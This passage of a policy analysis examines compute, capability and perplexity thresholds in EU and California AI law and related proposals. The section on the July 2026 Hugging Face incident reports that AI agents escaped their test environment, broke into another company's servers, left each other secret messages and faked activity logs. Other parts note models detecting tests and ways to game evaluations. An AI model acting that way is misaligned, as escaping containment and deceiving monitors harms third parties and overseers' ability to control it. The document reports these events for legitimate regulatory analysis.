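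No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. This is weak evidence that rebuttal is impractical, because few providers may have tried. The duties are bearable, and the largest developers could hardly deny being at the frontier. The Commission may also keep commercially sensitive details out of its public list of systemic-risk models. Rebuttal is most useful to the developer of a narrow or ageing model slightly above 10^25, and it becomes easier as the leading models get further ahead, because the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification. For new models near the threshold, rebuttals could informally raise it case by case. If the Commission published summaries of its decisions, with trade secrets removed, other developers could judge their chances and outsiders would have their first real evidence of how often the threshold misclassifies models.

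## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

California uses the same proxy as the European Union but sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with that threshold in 2024, partly because he thought size was the wrong thing to measure, but the state adopted it in 2025. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into another company's servers, and a state official told legislators that the law had not required a report.

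### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the compute figure by regulation from 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

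Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was worried about both false negatives (dangerous small models the bill would miss) and false positives (harmless large models it would burden). False negatives were a poor reason for a veto, which left models of every size as unregulated as before. The worry about false positives was more serious, though SB 1047 would not have banned a model for its size. The compute threshold determined which developers had to assess their models, and they could release a model or not depending on the result. The developer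 of a harmless model above the threshold would still have had to pay for the audits and the shutdown system, and would have risked a lawsuit if the state disagreed with the assessment.

### The same number in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A California Legislature analysis of the bill quotes an argument in support that this threshold covers only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

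A developer that trains such a model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with high revenues must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General must go to court to collect them.

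These duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047, so the same crude trigger is easier to justify. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 are consistent on false positives, because lighter duties are justified at a lower probability that a covered model is dangerous. The two decisions are harder to reconcile on false negatives, because SB 53 misses small, dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have. Legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

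SB 53 is less flexible than SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, late amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Requiring legislation gives the threshold a stronger democratic basis but makes it more likely to go out of date.

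Some of the statute's details reduce false positives. A foundation model must be designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which should exclude a system that only generates video. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the statute does not cover a startup that makes modest changes to another developer's very large model. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, whereas the European Commission counts that compute if the data is private.

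The statute does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute, only its release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts in a transparency report. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission and explain its compute estimate. A Californian developer decides for itself whether a model is over the threshold, and outsiders usually cannot check. The developer also has no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless, although it can contest an alleged violation in court before it pays anything.

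The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two. New York's bill, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, with a $100 million cost test. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, which addressed one way a capable model can fall below a compute threshold.

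### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI later disclosed its models' role. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

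Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It is unclear from the quote which threshold he meant. A developer must report an incident only if it involves one of the developer's frontier models, which are defined by a compute threshold, and is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the statute recognises.

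| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The conduct fits, but the reported harm is far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
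| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In the second row, a catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, but nobody has reported damage near that scale.

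The fourth kind requires no actual harm, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident. Mission Local cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The statute excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but the agents were taking a hacking test, which is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

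It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that hide their activity and attack an outside company without instructions seem to make a disaster more likely. But these agents were after test answers, and a successful attack on one platform falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The statute does not specify how large an increase is material. An official could reasonably decide either way, and Snow's conclusion is easier to defend if his office had not yet seen the evidence of faked logs.

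The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident, since reports are only "encouraged" for models below it, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train the two models. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose compute, so Snow would have needed information from outside the statute's reporting system to rely on the threshold. More likely, the state applied the definition of a critical safety incident, which would have been enough to exclude the break-in regardless of the models' training compute.

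The reason was probably not that OpenAI had yet to release the models. The statute requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if unreleased models were exempt. California's law is broader here than the EU's, which may not cover a model still in testing. But California defines a frontier model as one whose training has already used more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through training may not yet qualify.

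The law defines incidents too narrowly, given how little it requires developers to report. A report consists of a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and a note on internal use, and it is exempt from the public records law. Such a report might cost a developer a few thousand dollars in staff time, so even a small chance that it helps officials prevent a disaster would justify it. Yet three of the four definitions require death, injury or catastrophic damage, by which time the state would probably know about the incident anyway. The main argument for a narrower duty is that officials could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones, and *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort reports as one of the main choices in implementing the law. That concern supports describing serious near misses better rather than requiring that somebody be hurt.

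SB 1047 would have come closer. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example through a covered model acting autonomously without a user's request. That definition did not require an injury either, but the state would still have had to show the increase in risk and the model's compute. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also for Mission Local, reports that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to replace the original bill with the narrower one.

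### Attempts to close the gap

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law Constantin notes the company had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed definition of these incidents would include conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. A break-in like July's would qualify even if it caused no injury, but the law would still apply only to frontier models, so the compute threshold would remain.

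Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI in November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes allegations of both deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. A lawsuit can address conduct that a statute failed to anticipate, but it has the weakness Shavell identified when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

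Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts.

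*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

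None of these listed recommendations sets a new compute threshold or mentions the existing one. Read literally, standards for "all AI companies" would make a threshold unnecessary for those duties. The duties would then cover every dangerous developer, but they would also burden companies whose models could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. That is sensible for a duty that takes little work, such as reporting a serious break-in, but hard to justify for independent testing at every stage unless the testing becomes lighter as the risk falls. Legislators would need some measure of risk to adjust the testing this way, and they may well choose compute again.

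An emergency shutdown needs a different trigger because it is among the heaviest burdens a state could impose on a developer. Only evidence about a particular model's behaviour could justify it. The developer would also need a quick hearing afterwards, since an emergency leaves little time for one beforehand.

Legislators may take this up soon. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due around the same time. The department must consider much the same practical properties that Bommasani and colleagues listed for choosing a threshold. It must also align its advice with any federal definition that is consistent with the statute's purposes, so a lower federal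 threshold could lead to a lower one in California.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. On 30 November, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, the former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks objected to the figure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that it was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and so could impose costs on startups and independent developers that richer companies could absorb more easily.

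Rough arithmetic supports part of this objection. On the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $11 million, compared with $110 million for 10^26. A well-funded startup could afford the smaller run, though few independent developers could. A $2 million compliance bill would add about 18% to the cost of the smaller run but less than 2% to the cost of the larger one.

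But the proposal is for large developers, so a startup below whatever size test Congress chooses would be exempt however much compute it used. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that copies SB 53's structure, in which the basic duties apply to any developer above the compute threshold and only the heavier ones depend on revenue. The objection would also matter if Congress set the size test low, or if large developers passed their costs on to startups by charging more for the models those startups build on.

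Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, a threshold of 10^25 is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested, and a threshold of 10^26 excludes most of a leading developer's new models. Training a single model above 10^26 would still make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but the company would not have to publish the statute's transparency report for models below that level or report incidents involving them.

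McCandlish gave neither a total for each model nor the method of counting. "Most" could mean that the small, cheap models are below the threshold and the most capable one is above it, which would be consistent with Sacks's figure for the leading models. The total also depends on the counting method. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the Commission's rules but could be 8 × 10^25 under SB 53. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

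It is still useful evidence, because Anthropic was supporting a threshold that would cover more of its own models and so had less reason to understate their compute than a company trying to escape regulation. Sacks might reply that an established company gains from rules that cost its smaller rivals relatively more. That is a good reason to check the figures, which Congress could do by requiring developers to report training totals confidentially, along with how they calculated them.

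### What a tenfold reduction does to the errors

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Going by its forecast for 10^25, a threshold ten times lower would catch only a little more than twice as many, before any exemption for small developers.

In an invented example with similar proportions, 80 models are above 10^26 and another 100 are between 10^25 and 10^26. Twelve models are dangerous: 8 in the top group, 3 in the middle and 1 below 10^25.

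| | Threshold at 10^26 | Threshold at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Models caught | 80 | 180 |
| Dangerous models caught | 8 | 11 |
| False positives | 72 | 169 |
| False negatives | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 10% | 6% |

Lowering the threshold prevents three false negatives but adds 97 false positives, so precision among the 100 newly caught models is only 3%. The overall precision of 6% is misleading when judging whether the change is worthwhile, because it includes the 80 models that the higher threshold already caught.

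If a disclosure duty costs $2 million per model, extending it to the middle group costs the developers of harmless models $194 million. The extension is worthwhile if disclosure averts an average loss of at least $65 million per dangerous model, compared with $18 million in the top group. The required benefit is more than three times as high as at 10^26, but a 6.5% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss would meet it. A release ban costing $300 million per model would have to avert about $9.7 billion per dangerous model in the middle group. A legislature could reasonably require disclosure from 10^25 and reserve any heavier duty for models above 10^26, or for models that fail a test of dangerous capability.

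The result depends on which compute group the dangerous models fall in. The example assumes that dangerous models are much more common in the top group, which is less plausible if leading developers now release most of their models below 10^26. If the middle group contained 8 dangerous models instead of 3, disclosure would need to avert only $23 million in harm per dangerous model. Publishing reliable compute totals would therefore help the debate more than arguing about whether 10^25 sounds high or low.

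A lower threshold also changes which developers have a reason to game it. At 10^26, a leading developer with a model just above the threshold could avoid the rule by trimming a training run or choosing a favourable way to count compute. At 10^25, it would have to cut its compute by about 90%, which would seriously hurt performance. The borderline cases would mostly come from smaller companies, some of which might limit their training to stay below the threshold. That lost training is a harm caused by the restriction, even though those companies are never counted as false positives.

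Lowering the threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in. The state would still have had to classify the break-in as a critical safety incident, and nobody had died or suffered a reported injury. If legislators broadened only the definition of an incident, the same break-in by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, would still go unreported.

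## Capability tests as triggers

A capability threshold can catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. But it requires testing the model, and the result depends on who does the testing and how hard they try. AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use, and they usually run the tests too.

### From a threat to a restriction

In their safety frameworks, AI developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

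Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks, such as virology questions, a written planning exercise or a harmless simulation of the main steps. In one design that the Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation with and without the model, and evaluators measure "uplift", which is how much the model raises their success rate. Uplift matters more than the raw score because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

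The evaluators also try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. They may refine the prompts, supply a web browser and other tools, allow several attempts at each task, and use a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The company then compares the score with its threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards, which range from filters on dangerous conversations to a halt in release or training.

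Each stage between a test score and actual harm makes the score a less reliable predictor of that harm. A model could answer every virology question correctly and still be useless to someone who cannot keep cells alive. It could also fail a long planning exercise but still help an attacker with the one step he was stuck on.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed if-then commitments of this kind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later warned in a call for research that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role such commitments give them. California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish and follow one, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that developers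 can revise their commitments at will. It recommends federal minimum standards, with thresholds based on a model's behaviour or test results, and government examiners to check them.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), patterned after the biosafety levels for laboratories. Under the version in force in early 2025, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could not rule out that the model met the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold, as it had for earlier models, but it had not established that the model did.

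In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This is substantial uplift in writing a plan, but the trial did not test how much the model would help someone carry one out.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the "High" safeguards as a precaution.

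Both decisions are easy to defend under the break-even rule. Neither company withheld its product. The safeguards mainly blocked a narrow range of conversations and made the models harder to steal or misuse, so even a small chance of preventing a pandemic would justify them. False positives mostly affect users, such as a vaccine researcher whose legitimate question sets off a filter and who may never learn why. The decisions are weaker evidence of what either company would do if a threshold required it to give up a profitable release.

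In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports. One reason it gave for the change was that its quick biology tests had become inconclusive. Its models passed them, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high.

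### Twelve successes in twenty tasks

Some of this uncertainty comes from small samples. Suppose a framework requires safeguards for any model that can complete more than 50% of a certain kind of dangerous task. Evaluators give the model 20 such tasks and it completes 12, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, calculated with the standard Wilson method, is about 39% to 78%, so the evaluators can't be confident that the model is above or below the threshold.

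With 20 tasks, any score from 6 to 14 is inconclusive in this sense. Whether a model with such a score faces safeguards depends on the framework's rule for inconclusive results. The table gives the probability that a model would face safeguards under three possible rules.

| Apply safeguards | Successes needed | True rate 60% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the model is clearly above the line | 15 or more | 13% | 0.2% |
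| If the score is at least 50% | 10 or more | 87% | 24% |
| Unless the model is clearly below the line | 6 or more | 99.8% | 87% |

A company that waits for proof misses the more capable model seven times out of eight. Anthropic's policy of early 2025 worked like the last rule, which almost never misses that model but usually also catches the weaker one. The choice of rule matters more here than moving the threshold by a few points.

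More tasks would narrow the interval. A model that completes 60 of 100 has an interval of 50.2% to 69.1%, with the lower end just above the line. But good tasks are expensive, especially if volunteers must work on them for days, and 100 variations on one laboratory procedure give much less information than 100 different problems.

An inconclusive result can also justify a restriction. Suppose dangerous models complete 60% of such tasks, harmless ones complete 40%, and 10% of the models tested are dangerous. A result of twelve successes and eight failures is about five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so it raises the probability of danger from 10% to 36%. That is enough to justify the $300 million release ban in the earlier example, which broke even at 23%. Scientists use the 95% standard to avoid announcing false discoveries, but a regulator weighs different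 costs and has no particular reason to adopt it.

### Errors that more tasks will not fix

A test score's confidence interval covers only sampling error. It assumes that the evaluators got the model's best performance, and they may not have. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompting, tools and light additional training. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. If evaluators leave out a technique that attackers later discover, the test can produce a false negative.

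Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores and make a model look more capable than it would be on unfamiliar problems. Models train on internet text, which may include the test and its answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked for this by writing new questions to match a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

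A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, after which it can't distinguish a model slightly above a threshold from one far beyond it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written at Epoch AI with funding from Google DeepMind, describes a partial remedy that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score rises with the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests together. Epoch AI publishes the resulting scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic used its own version to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index can still be wrong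 if test questions leaked into training data or if testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. It also measures general ability, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows much about pathogens.

Models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is becoming a less reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere.

When developers test their own models, they gain from some of these errors and lose from others. Weak elicitation keeps a model below the threshold, which saves the developer money and leaves the public with the risk, so the developer has little reason to keep trying after a reassuring result. Leaked questions raise a model's scores, which helps sell it when the test is a commercial benchmark but makes it look more dangerous when the test measures weapons capability. The developer therefore has a reason to look for leaks in the weapons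 test and overlook them in the benchmarks it uses for marketing. Saturation tends to hurt a developer under a precautionary framework, because a saturated test can no longer rule out danger. The developer may then switch to a harder test, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it wanted a better measurement or a lower score.

The two decisions of 2025 went against the companies' immediate interests, so self-testing doesn't always favor the company. But outsiders couldn't tell how many close calls had gone the other way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' claims. It ranks audits at four levels by how little they rely on the company's own claims. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors would choose their own measures,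 and companies could correct factual errors without controlling the conclusions. This arrangement resembles due process for the developer, though the report is about private audits and not state restrictions.

In September 2026 frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Government testing before release would end the developer's control over the test, but would also give officials more power over what is released.

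### A limit set by perplexity

The newest proposal would replace many separate tests with one number from early in a model's development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a common measure. On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their plan would require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

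Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A developer takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Researchers also call a newly trained model's log-perplexity its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning follows, and rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its developer wants.

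Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

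The proposal has advantages over both older triggers. Developers can forecast loss and watch it during training, so they could stop before crossing a limit, whereas most dangerous-capability tests need a finished model. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't measure. This matters more now because some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

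OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a safeguard once a model is inside the window. The recent rate is based on only a few models and a small test set of OpenAI's own code, so it may not last.

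Log-perplexity per token is harder to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log-probabilities of its tokens add up to 900 for each model. If one lab divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

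### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's article in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called the article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

It leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

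| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o1 and o3, which were more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A limit on loss should therefore produce few of the worst false positives, such as stopping a weak model that predicts text very well, but it can produce many false negatives.

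There is still a case for stopping GPT-4.5. It was a better starting point than the model beneath o3, and the same reinforcement learning might have turned it into something stronger than o3. Comparing finished products is therefore not quite the right test if the aim is to limit what developers can build next. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from GPT-4.5.

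In November, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. The study covered 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would move their best researchers to work the cap didn't restrict.

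The second drawback Kaplan raises is gaming. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he thinks a company could make its loss worse at almost no cost without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but other tricks are less obvious. A developer could assign 3% of the probability in every prediction to a meaningless token, then discard that token when people use the model. The model's log-perplexity would rise by about 0.03, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Auditors could undo this trick if they had access to the model and knew to look for it.

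A cap on pretraining would still push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan regards as the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that gains made outside pretraining could undermine rules based on pretraining scale.

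Pachocki anticipated part of this. He asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity and, according to Larsen and colleagues, listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's challenges. They add that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit ended. The proposal also names nobody to decide whether a company has complied. Larsen and colleagues still favour it because they think an incomplete limit is better than none and companies could amend it later. That seems right as long as the limit doesn't prevent a better one, a risk they acknowledge but consider small.

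Kaplan would track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures would catch cases that a loss limit misses, but they bring back the difficulties of ordinary testing. A company that wanted a low capability score could elicit the model's abilities badly, which is at least as easy as raising its perplexity. Anthropic also has a greater stake in this approach than OpenAI, because it has used such an index in its own evaluations. For a duty as heavy as a halt in training, a loss limit and capability tests would work better together. A low loss could trigger a pause for testing, and poor results on monitoring could justify a longer halt.

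### Within a year of the best models

All these thresholds need updating as models improve, unless the law defines them relative to the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The EU also defines its category of high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but does not specify how far behind a model must fall to leave the category.

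The one-year definition lets developers know the threshold a year in advance, if a model counts as within a year of the frontier whenever it beats the best model of twelve months ago. According to Ivanov, the top score on the Epoch index has recently risen by about 16.6 points a year. If the best model scores 160 today, the current threshold is about 143 and next year's will be 160. A company with a model at 150 knows it has duties now and can expect them to end within a year. If the threshold were instead a fraction of the largest known training run, a rival's announcement of a larger run could change the company's duties overnight.

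Unreleased models complicate a threshold based on the state of the art. 机器之心 reported three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best released model. If such models count towards the state of the art, outsiders can't work out the threshold, and one company's secret progress raises it and relieves competitors of their duties. It is better to calculate the threshold from released models and apply it to internal ones as well. The threshold would then be public and slightly lower, and a developer could not avoid it by withholding its strongest model.

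OpenAI's comparison with people is a steadier reference point because human ability changes much less from year to year. But it is hard to say how far a model exceeds people at tasks no person can do. Regulators would also have to decide whether to compare models with novices or experts, and whether those people may use AI. ARI would start with a fixed compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a spending test, then have the regulator adopt a definition based on capabilities once one is workable.

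A relative definition suits duties meant to find out what the newest models can do, such as audits and extensive testing, because it covers few companies and focuses attention on unfamiliar capabilities. Safeguards against weapons should instead depend on a fixed level of capability, but the number of models above a fixed level keeps growing. Once small developers can reach that level cheaply, some will publish their models for anyone to download, and conversation filters are of little use if users can remove them.

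## Obligations that depend on a developer's size

A legislature can also impose duties on the company that builds AI models, regardless of what any one model can do. This is called entity-based regulation, and American law has long used it for banks and insurers. The trigger is usually how much the company earns or how much it spends on research.

### Dangers that belong to the company

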